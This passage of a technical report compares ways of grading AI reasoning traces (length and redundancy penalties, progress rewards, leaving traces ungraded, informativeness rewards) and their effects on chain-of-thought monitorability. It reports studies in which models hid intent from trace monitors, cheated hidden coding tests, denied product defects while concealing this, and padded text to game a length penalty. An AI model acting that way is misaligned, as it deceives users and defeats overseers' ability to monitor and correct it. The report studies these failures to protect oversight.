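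The same post reports steady accuracy on the 2025 AIME during training. But the test used one attempt at each of 30 problems, so it could easily have missed a drop of several points.

Not every cut harms accuracy. The step-level penalties in *SCOPE-RL* shortened traces by about 16% with almost no change in accuracy. In *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026), a planning model's reasoning goes to a second model, the executor, which carries out the task. Rewarding the reasoning for how much it helped the executor gave better results and shorter traces (136 tokens against 166) than rewarding only the executor's success. *Leveraging Instruction Tuning and Merging for Reasoning Model Adaptation* (2026) reports a case in which traces became much shorter while scores on a summarisation task rose, though other aspects of the model also changed.

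Length alone can't identify waste. *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report*, which describes a system that predicts users' queries, points out that a short trace may be concise or a guess, and that a long one may be redundant or contain a necessary inference. The amount of reasoning needed also varies widely between questions. In *OptimalThinkingBench* (2025), Qwen3-235B answered 96.9% of simple questions correctly without a reasoning trace, but only 18.9% of hard ones. A penalty strong enough to remove the waste on simple questions could substantially reduce accuracy on hard ones.

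### Monitorability

Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found in *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025) that longer traces were generally easier to monitor. They also found that a smaller model reasoning for longer could match a larger one that reasoned briefly and be easier to monitor, though it used more computation in total. This suggests that a developer who shortens traces to save money may be giving up some oversight.

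But *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) reports that allowing longer contexts during training may limit gains in monitorability, even when it improves performance.

In the experiment by Anwar and colleagues, compression lowered monitorability on all three tests. A judge model rated each trace from 0 to 4 for legibility (whether a person could follow it) and for coverage (whether it included all the reasoning needed to reach the output). The monitorability score is the square root of the product of the two ratings.

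The losses were modest given that the traces had shrunk by two-thirds, and they were partly reversible. Further training that rewarded traces for being informative about the output recovered 56% of the loss on GPQA-Diamond while keeping 80% of the token savings. Rewarding the compressed model just for writing more was competitive with this method. But the length reward did little for models whose traces had become uninformative for other reasons, so added length seems to help mainly when the traces are uninformative because they are too short.

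The coverage rating requires a complete argument, which is more than some overseers need. Lewis-Lim and colleagues tested whether a monitor that read only the trace could detect a particular influence on an answer. In the first test, the model helped a user make a decision and could see or infer what the user wanted to hear. In the second, a medical question included a sentence favouring a wrong answer, such as a claim that most colleagues believed it. The monitor's score, between 0 and 1, was high only if it caught most real influences and raised few false alarms.

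On the first test, no trained model scored more than 0.08 below its original version, although some traces were 70% shorter. On the medical test, most models lost 0.1 or less. The exception was L1 with a target of 512 tokens, which lowered all three models' scores by more than 0.2. Qwen3-4B fell from 0.87 to 0.62.

Disclosing what influenced an answer may take only one sentence, which would explain why the disclosure often survives. When it didn't survive on the medical test, some traces no longer mentioned the misleading sentence, and others mentioned it but didn't give it as the reason for the answer.

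The drop in score depended more on how much training had shortened a model's traces than on their final length (a correlation of 0.68 across all settings). Olmo3-7B with the 512-token target wrote longer traces than Qwen3-8B trained with ThinkPrune, yet scored 0.49 against 0.83. The correlation is better evidence than this comparison, which involves two different models. It suggests that developers can't make compression safe just by setting one minimum trace length for all models.

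### Faithfulness

Lewis-Lim and colleagues also measured faithfulness, by which they mean how much a trace helps another model predict the first model's answers to related questions. If the predictor is right with probability a without the trace and b with it, the score is

(b − a) / (1 − a)

For example, a predictor that improves from 60% to 72% has closed 30% of the gap to perfect prediction.

Faithfulness fell significantly in 11 of the 15 combinations of model and penalty. For Olmo3-7B, L1 shortened traces by about 70% and cut the faithfulness score from 38.4% to around 21%. For Qwen3-8B, the group penalty shortened traces by 65%, but the score rose from 29.8% to 33.1%.

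The losses came mainly from the models becoming less consistent, so even a perfect explanation would have predicted their next answer less well. The original Olmo3-7B predicted diabetes for every patient with a diabetic glucose level and for only 1% of the rest. After training with a 1,000-token target, it predicted diabetes for 91% of the first group and about a quarter of patients with normal glucose. Its traces still named glucose as the main risk factor, but its answers followed glucose less reliably.

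Feron's post reports an increase in faithfulness on a different test. The researchers added a hint to each multiple-choice question and looked at cases where it changed the model's answer. They counted a trace as faithful if it gave the hint as a reason. The share of faithful traces rose as the length penalty shortened the model's traces, even though the strongest training cut output to about 15% of its original length. Shorter answers tended to be more faithful anyway, but the post estimates that this tendency leaves about 59% of the increase unexplained.

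An earlier paper, *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, found the opposite by searching for keywords from the hint. The post argues that this method counts traces that mention a hint only to dismiss it. When the researchers applied their stricter definition to that paper's models, faithfulness rose there too.

Heavy compression therefore doesn't always hide an influence. The type of penalty may explain some of the difference. L1 requires a particular length regardless of the question, whereas the penalty in the post compares correct attempts at the same problem. The group penalty that Lewis-Lim and colleagues tested also does this, and it avoided the large losses on the medical test. But all these models were small, with 8 billion parameters or fewer, and the post doesn't convincingly explain its result.

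It also found that the compressed model, when asked to reorganise some code and return all of it, often left out sections that needed no changes. A judge reading the traces could not detect these omissions. Performance recovered fully when the researchers rearranged the code so that a later section did need a change. The model had skipped only copying unchanged code, but a user who wanted the whole file would still have received a broken one.

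### Is a redundancy penalty like a penalty on suspicious content?

Baker, Huizinga and colleagues found in 2025 that training a model hard against a monitor that reads its reasoning trace can teach it to hide its intent while it continues to misbehave. If penalising redundant steps had the same effect, the shorter traces would hardly be worth it.

Lewis-Lim and colleagues describe a plain length penalty as pressure on the length of a trace and not on its content. Suppose the pens prompt says that the user's teacher expects £9, and the model writes, "The teacher expects £9, so I'll say that." A length penalty counts this sentence the same as any other of its length. A penalty on suspicious content targets it specifically, so the model scores better by dropping it, whether or not it still defers to the teacher.

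Whether a redundancy penalty especially discourages disclosures depends on how it identifies redundancy. If it compares each sentence with earlier ones and penalises repetition, it has no special effect on disclosures. But if a judge asks whether each step brings the solution closer, the judge will penalise the remark about the teacher, because it doesn't help calculate the price of 12 pens. The model then learns to leave out the sentence an overseer most needs, even though nobody meant to penalise it. No experiment described here tests this directly. An easy test would be to train one model with a plain length penalty and another with such a judge, then compare how often each discloses an influence at the same average length.

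The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) advises developers, where appropriate, not to train traces for any purpose other than improving outputs and actions. Read strictly, this would rule out a penalty meant only to save money or to make traces look tidy.

The advice is cautious, and grading traces directly may sometimes do little harm. OpenAI found that it had accidentally graded traces during some of its reinforcement learning, and concluded that this was unlikely to have substantially affected monitorability. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees. Leaving traces ungraded doesn't fully protect them, because *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* found that training on outputs alone can also make traces less revealing.

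### Penalties on a share

One length penalty failed for a simpler reason. When Baherwani and colleagues had Qwen3-235B write traces for two word problems at a time, one of their rewards was

R = correct − L₂ / (L₁ + L₂)

where correct is 1 if the second answer is right and 0 if not, and L₁ and L₂ are the lengths of the first and second traces. Once the researchers had added a monitor, the model met this penalty by writing at great length about the first problem.

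Lengthening the first trace is the easier way to raise the reward. If both traces are 100 tokens long, a correct answer earns 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Halving the second trace raises the reward to about 0.67 but risks a wrong answer. Lengthening the first trace to 900 tokens raises it to 0.9 without that risk, although the model now writes five times as much in total. The extra text did not contribute to the graded answer, and the model wrote it because of a length penalty.

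A model can reduce a penalty on any share of its text by adding to the rest. If a developer penalises the percentage of steps that are redundant, a model can keep all of those steps and split its useful ones into smaller steps. In the pens trace, dividing step 2 into two useful steps lowers the redundant share from 4/6 to 4/7 without removing any redundant text. *SCOPE-RL* uses shares of this kind, but its separate factor for the number of steps limits what a model can gain by splitting them.

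A penalty on the number of redundant tokens closes this loophole, because adding other text never lowers that number. But the penalty still depends on a grader that can identify redundant tokens, and graders are much worse at that than at finding mistakes.

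## How should the grade differ between selection, training and monitoring?

A grader that picks among finished solutions or watches for errors can usually accept harmless steps that make no progress. A grader used in training should not reward them, because the model will write more of whatever is rewarded. It is less settled whether training should penalise such steps or leave reasoning traces ungraded.

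Developers have five main policies available. They can accept unproductive steps as correct, give them zero credit, penalize them slightly, read the trace without grading it, or reward the trace for being informative about the model's output.

### Accept them as correct

Lightman and colleagues accepted neutral steps in their main results, and graders with only two labels must do the same. The best argument for accepting them is that a grader that penalised idle steps would also penalise some useful ones, since Xia and colleagues found that redundant steps are harder to identify than wrong ones.

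Accepting idle steps matters even more for a monitor that halts a model at the first bad step. Suppose 5% of a model's steps are idle remarks, scattered at random. If the monitor treated them as bad, only about 8% of 50-step traces would finish (0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.08).

Validity grades could also help in training, because a reward for the final answer alone treats the correct and wrong steps in a solution alike. Xie and colleagues judged every step in 1,000 solutions by an 8-billion-parameter model. They found that 18.2% of the steps were wrong in solutions with a correct answer, and 49.9% were correct in solutions with a wrong answer.

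Accepting harmless steps that do no work fails in training when each accepted step adds to the grade, as happened when step scores were summed. It is safer when the grade is the lowest step score and a program also checks the answer.

### Give them zero credit

A progress reward gives a step no credit unless it changes the chance of a correct answer. Setlur and colleagues, its main proponents, reject the common view that a process reward should judge whether a step is correct or relevant, partly because a model may need to write trivial or repetitive steps on the way to an answer. Zero credit doesn't penalize these steps, and the method keeps the reward for a correct answer, which can still reinforce them.

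There is also a good case for using progress rewards in search, where a grader decides which unfinished solutions to continue. In one example, one step starts from a promising position and lowers the chance of success by 5 percentage points, while another starts from a weaker position and raises it by 20 points. A search that ranks positions by their chance of success may keep the result of the first step and drop that of the second. Setlur and colleagues found that search guided partly by progress was over 8% more accurate than using a model trained on final answers to pick among finished solutions, and used 1.5 to 5 times less computation.

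Ranking finished solutions to the same problem by total progress gives the same order as ranking them by their final estimated chance of success, because they all start from the same chance.

### Can a progress reward pay for filler?

Giving zero credit to steps that do no work has a weakness if a developer measures progress by the model's own success rate, because filler can raise that rate. Suppose the developer stops the model after each step and makes it answer at once. On the equation problems described earlier, DeepSeek V3 was right 31% of the time without filler and 61% with it, so a row of dots would earn 0.30, twice as much as the division in the pens trace. The measurement would be accurate, since the model is more likely to be right after the dots, but the developer would be rewarding computation that the text does not show.

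This matters less if the model can go on reasoning after each step. A model that still has thousands of tokens to write should gain little from a few dots, so its estimated chance of success would barely change. Measuring progress by forcing the model to answer immediately takes less compute but is more vulnerable to this problem.

Rewarding correct answers has the same weakness. Setlur and colleagues showed that it leads to the same updates as rewarding progress measured by the model's own success rate, so either reward would reinforce filler that helps. But when Baherwani and colleagues trained a model on correct answers, it did not learn to benefit from its filler. None of the studies described here rewarded a model for progress and then looked for filler, so what follows about remedies is untested reasoning.

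A separate prover is the obvious remedy, but existing provers are often closely related to the model in training. Setlur and colleagues build some of theirs by giving the model several attempts, and *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) uses the best of four attempts by the starting model. Filler that helps the model would presumably help these provers too. A developer could instead pick a different model that gains nothing from dots, or subtract the gain that dots alone produce:

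credit = V(trace + step) − V(trace + dots of equal length)

where V is the prover's chance of success. If "4 is even" and an equal number of dots both raise V from 60% to 64%, the remark earns nothing. If the division raises V to 80% where dots would raise it to 64%, it earns 0.16. The correction would be imperfect, because dots can also change how a model behaves.

Another remedy is to have a weak model read the trace so far and answer immediately. This is close to the V-information measure from the start of this report, with a reader too weak to do much computation. The reader could use the 4 from the division but would get nothing from "4 is even". It might also get nothing from a good plan, because it could not carry out the plan before answering. The closest experiment rewarded a planning model for how much its reasoning helped a second model. It produced shorter traces and better results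 but did not test for filler.

The developer could also measure progress on a paraphrased trace. This should avoid rewarding a code hidden in the exact wording. It would still reward filler unless the paraphraser dropped irrelevant remarks, since a paraphrase such as "four is an even number" gives a model as much room to compute as the original. Paraphrasing every step would also be slow.

Each of these remedies changes only the step grade. If the final-answer reward stays in place, it can still reinforce filler that helps the model.

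### Charge a small cost

Giving idle steps zero credit does not train a model to prefer the two-step solution to the six-step one, although the longer one takes more compute to generate and more time to read. A small penalty on those steps favors the shorter solution. Liu and colleagues use such a penalty in *SCOPE-RL*, and length penalties have a similar effect but are less selective.

The penalty for an unproductive step should be smaller than the average benefit of a check. In the earlier example, a habit of checking raised accuracy by one percentage point, so if a correct answer is worth 1, each check is worth 0.01 on average. A penalty of 0.02 per unproductive step would teach the model to stop checking, whereas a penalty of 0.005 would not. If the model slipped on 20% of problems and checks repaired half of those slips, a check would be worth 0.10, and the model could keep checking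 even with the 0.02 penalty.

In theory, a penalty of 0.02 would remove checks where they are rarely useful and keep them where they matter, but models do not always learn this distinction. In the compression experiment by Anwar and colleagues, a seemingly mild length penalty lowered the model's AIME score by 19 points. The policy's main failure is that the model learns to write less in general, as happened here. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* raises the related concern that a length penalty could lead a model to skip important reasoning steps.

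A developer could at least cap the total penalty for unproductive steps, so that a long trace on a hard problem would never lose most of the reward for a correct answer. Xie and colleagues use a similar limit. They give each type of credit or penalty a fixed budget, so a longer list of criteria cannot raise the total.

### Leave the trace ungraded

In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Tomek Korbak and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere argue for reading traces without grading them. When training rewards only the result, it shapes the trace much as it shapes the model's internal states, only by whether it helps produce a good result. The trace can therefore contain things the model would lose reward for showing in its output, such as an intention to misbehave. OpenAI compares such a trace to a person's private thoughts, and adds that training favours traces that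 help the model reach a high-reward answer, which connects their content to that answer.

The paper gives two reasons to expect useful content in an ungraded trace. On hard enough tasks, a model has to write its reasoning down, because the text is its only working memory for long chains of dependent steps. On easier tasks, it often writes its reasoning down anyway, but this reason is weaker because the habit can change.

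There is good evidence that traces from current training methods are worth reading. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that monitors with access to traces did better than monitors that saw only actions. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* reports that training on checkable outcomes can itself increase monitorability, apparently as the model's reasoning becomes narrower and more predictable. Very hard training tasks produced almost no gain in monitorability.

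When training doesn't grade individual steps, an unproductive step such as "4 is even" earns no reward for sounding reasonable, so the model can't pad its reasoning to raise a step grade. It can still write too much if the training formula divides by length, but developers can remove that bias without grading any text.

Leaving traces alone does not guarantee that they stay informative. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* shows that grading only outputs can still make traces less revealing, though it also offers two changes to training that improved the balance between monitorability and performance. In *Loss of Oversight*, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues drew on 25 expert interviews and concluded that the foundations of current oversight are likely to erode without effective intervention. Leaving traces alone would not reverse such a decline.

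It is also hard to carry out. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* warns that a later model could inherit some of the damage if developers use an affected model's traces to start its training. It also notes that Anthropic did not rely much on trace monitoring in its case for safety. Redwood Research's reviewer judged that OpenAI's investigation of its own accidental grading removed 80% of the extra concern the incident would otherwise have caused.

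Korbak and colleagues allow exceptions to the policy. They think it is plausible that some forms of process supervision could make models much safer, though this is far from clear. They say a developer might reasonably accept a small loss of monitorability in exchange for a dramatic gain in safety.

### Reward the trace for being informative

The fifth policy rewards a trace for making the model's output easier to predict. The reward is meant to increase the conditional mutual information I(O; Z | X), where X is the prompt, Z the trace and O the output. This is the average amount by which the trace reduces uncertainty about the output once the prompt is known.

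Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, proved that a trace with no such information cannot help a monitor. Let Y be the property that the monitor looks for, such as whether a program cheats on its tests. The most accuracy that an ideal monitor can gain from reading the trace as well as the prompt is

√(2 × I(Y; Z | X))

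But information about the output is not always information about Y. The total splits into two parts:

I(O; Z | X) = I(Y; Z | X) + I(O; Z | Y, X)

The last term covers everything else the trace reveals about the output. In the pens problem, a trace might show whether the model will write "£8" or "eight pounds". This information raises the total but does not help a monitor determine whether the answer is right.

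In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar and colleagues turn this quantity into a reward for a separate stage of training, with no reward for correct answers. The model writes n traces and outputs for the same prompt, and trace i earns

rᵢ = (1 / |oᵢ|) × [log π(oᵢ | x, zᵢ) − log((1/n) × Σₖ π(oᵢ | x, zₖ))]

where π(oᵢ | x, zᵢ) is the probability that the model gives to output oᵢ after trace zᵢ, and |oᵢ| is the output's length in tokens. The second logarithm uses the average probability of the same output across all n traces. A trace scores well if it makes its own output much more likely than the other traces do.

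Suppose the model tries the pens problem four times, and each answer is a single token. Three traces lead to £8, while one misreads the price and leads to £24. If the model gives £8 a probability of 0.98 after each good trace and 0.02 after the bad one, the average is 0.74, and each good trace earns log(0.98 / 0.74) ≈ 0.28. If it gives £24 a probability of 0.97 after the bad trace and 0.01 after each of the others, the average is 0.25, and the bad trace earns log(0.97 / 0.25) ≈ 1.36. The bad trace earns more because the reward measures how informative a trace is about its answer, and only the bad trace makes the unusual answer likely.

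Two additions limit this. The method caps rewards at the 75th percentile within each group, so that training concentrates on the least informative traces. It also restricts how far the model's outputs after a given trace can move from what the original model would have written after the same trace, which discourages the model from giving old wording a new private meaning. This restriction applies only to the output, so the model remains free to choose different traces.

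Anwar and colleagues tested the method on three models whose traces had become less useful in different ways. The first was the GPT-OSS-120B model they had compressed with a length penalty. The second was a 7-billion-parameter coding model, trained under pressure from a monitor, that often wrote programs that passed the visible tests but failed hidden ones. The third was a customer-support model that had learned from synthetic documents to deny product defects and be less open about it in its traces.

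| Degraded model | What a monitor or judge could see | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
| Compressed, on GPQA-Diamond | Monitorability 3.48 → 3.66 out of 4 | Accuracy 44.3% → 46.6% |
| Coding | Cheating programs detected 1.4% → 37.4% | Correct programs 11.2% → 48.6% |
| Customer support | False denials detected 39.5% → 93.1% | Defects denied 55.6% → 24.5% |

The monitor rarely raised false alarms on the coding model's honest programs, though the rate rose from 2.9% to 3.9%. It still missed most of the remaining cheating. Recovery was weakest for the compressed model on AIME, where training restored 24% of the lost monitorability. Accuracy there reached 64.2%, below the original 77.9%.

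The coding model's behaviour improved almost entirely because of its new reasoning traces. When the researchers gave those traces to the old model, it wrote correct programs 47.6% of the time, compared with 12.0% after its own traces. The old model could already write good code, and training had moved it towards reasoning that led to good code.

This policy conflicts with a strict rule against grading traces directly. But the reward uses no monitor's verdicts and no labels for good or bad behaviour, so training gives the model no particular monitor to evade. Anwar and colleagues also found no meaningful increase in the compressed model's control over its traces after adjusting for length. They acknowledge that the gains may not survive further training or deliberate evasion.

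A deeper problem is that the model scores its own traces. Their earlier paper notes that a monitor which uses the model's own predictions can easily interpret its reasoning, even when outsiders would struggle to. The same should be true of the reward, so if a trace already contained a code that the model understood, the code could earn credit, because the limit on outputs only discourages new meanings. A separate reader model would be a natural check, but this is again reasoning that the experiments did not test.

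### Would that discourage padding?

Probably not much. The reward has no charge for length, and a remark that leaves the output equally predictable earns nothing either way.

Repeating the answer does not seem to raise the score. On 50 science questions, Anwar and colleagues replaced whole traces with just the final answer and scored them with a trained model. In thousandths of a natural-log unit per output token, one copy of the answer scored 102.7, five copies scored 102.3, and the original reasoning scored 100.1. Putting the answer after a trace from an unrelated question lowered the score to −105.9, with a wide margin of error, so grossly irrelevant text can lower the score substantially. The test did not cover remarks that are at least about the right problem, such as "4 is even".

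Some traces did get longer during training. On SCRUPLES, a set of anecdotes in which the model judges who was in the wrong, the average trace grew from 33 sentences to 61, while the share of passages that noticeably changed the probability of the final answer fell from 7.3% to 4.3%. In one published trace, the trained model goes over the question and the required answer format several times before it considers the case. The share of traces with at least one influential passage rose from 15% to 18%, but that difference is within the margin of error.

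In other tests, length and usefulness did not rise together. On HarmBench, which contains harmful requests, the average trace shrank from 482 tokens to 429, but a monitor that read parts of the traces became better at predicting whether the response would be safe. The average of its accuracies on safe and unsafe cases rose from 63.8% to 74.6%. The traces were limited to 500 tokens, which left little room for padding.

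The limit on outputs seems to do more than the information reward to keep traces short. Without the limit, the compressed model's traces averaged 1,931 tokens on GPQA-Diamond instead of 515, and accuracy fell from 46.6% to 27.4%. Monitorability also fell, so the extra text did not help the judge.

For comparison, Anwar and colleagues also trained the coding and customer-support models with a reward for length alone, which mostly produced padding. The customer-support model wrote long, repetitive procedures, and 179 of its 800 traces never finished. When the length-rewarded coding traces had the same average length as the informative ones, the monitor caught only 3.9% of cheating programs.

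### The policies side by side

The table shows the pens trace's grade under each policy, using the invented scores from earlier sections. The small penalty is 0.005 per unproductive step, in addition to the progress reward.

| Policy | "12 / 3 = 4" | "4 is even" | The check | Whole trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept as correct | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.90, by the minimum |
| Zero credit | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |
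| Small cost | 0.15 | −0.005 | −0.005 | 0.18 |
| Ungraded | – | – | – | 1, for the right answer |
| Informative | – | – | – | 0.28 in the example above, or about 0 if every attempt gives £8 |

Without the small cost, "4 is even" would score no worse than writing nothing. The same cost applies to the check. If the check had exposed a slip in step 4, it would have raised the chance of success and earned a progress reward. The cost would not have applied, because the check would have been productive.

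The policies also suit different uses:

| Policy | Best-of-N selection | Reinforcement learning | Live monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept as correct | Good default | Risky if extra steps can raise the total | Good default for catching errors |
| Zero credit | No different from ranking by the final estimate, but useful in search | Best-supported step reward against padding, with a suitable prover | Poor alarm, because a stalled model may be doing nothing wrong |
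| Small cost | Reasonable tie-breaker | Can remove checks and useful working | Too many false alarms |
| Ungraded | Choose by final answers, for example by majority vote | Safest default for traces that people want to monitor | Read the trace, but keep the verdict out of training |
| Informative | Untested, and could favour a clear mistake | Promising for repairing damaged traces | Improves what the monitor reads, but is not an alarm |

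A small penalty for idle remarks is much safer in selection than in training because the model never adapts to it. If two solutions have the same validity score, choosing the one with fewer idle remarks saves the reader time. But selection becomes training if the developer later trains a model on the chosen solutions. Monitoring can have a similar effect. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* points out that developers who use what they read in traces to fix their training environments may put indirect pressure on traces across successive training runs.

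### Record redundancy separately

A developer can measure redundancy without rewarding or punishing it. Song and colleagues ask language models to give each step two scores from −1 to +1. Validity runs from completely wrong to completely correct, and redundancy runs from absolutely necessary to completely removable. *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* (2026) uses nearly the same instructions. On these scales, "12 / 3 = 4" might get +1 for validity and −1 for redundancy, "4 is even" might get +1 and +1, and the check might get +1 and +0.5.

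The developer could then use the validity score for selection and error monitoring, and only log the redundancy score. If redundancy rose during training while accuracy stayed flat, the developer would have reason to look for padding. The logged score would be more trustworthy than one used as a reward, because training would not have rewarded the model for fooling that grader.

Even a poor grader can reveal a trend. Suppose it flags 60% of redundant steps and, by mistake, 20% of useful ones. If p is the true share of redundant steps, the share it flags is

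0.6p + 0.2(1 − p) = 0.2 + 0.4p

When p rises from 20% to 40%, the flagged share rises from 28% to 36%. With 10,000 steps in each sample, chance would rarely produce a gap that large, although many individual grades would be wrong. The estimate depends on the grader's error rates staying constant as the model's style changes, so people would need to regrade a small sample periodically.

The log could also include legibility and coverage, the two ratings that Anwar and colleagues used. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) provides a prompt with which any generally capable language model can score traces for these. A rise in redundancy with steady coverage would suggest added padding. If both fell, the model might be leaving out reasoning that an overseer needs.

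When the log shows a problem, the developer should first look for what is rewarding the extra text, such as a sum of step scores or a formula that divides by length. Penalising the flagged steps would make the log part of the reward and could teach the model to write extra text that the log doesn't flag.
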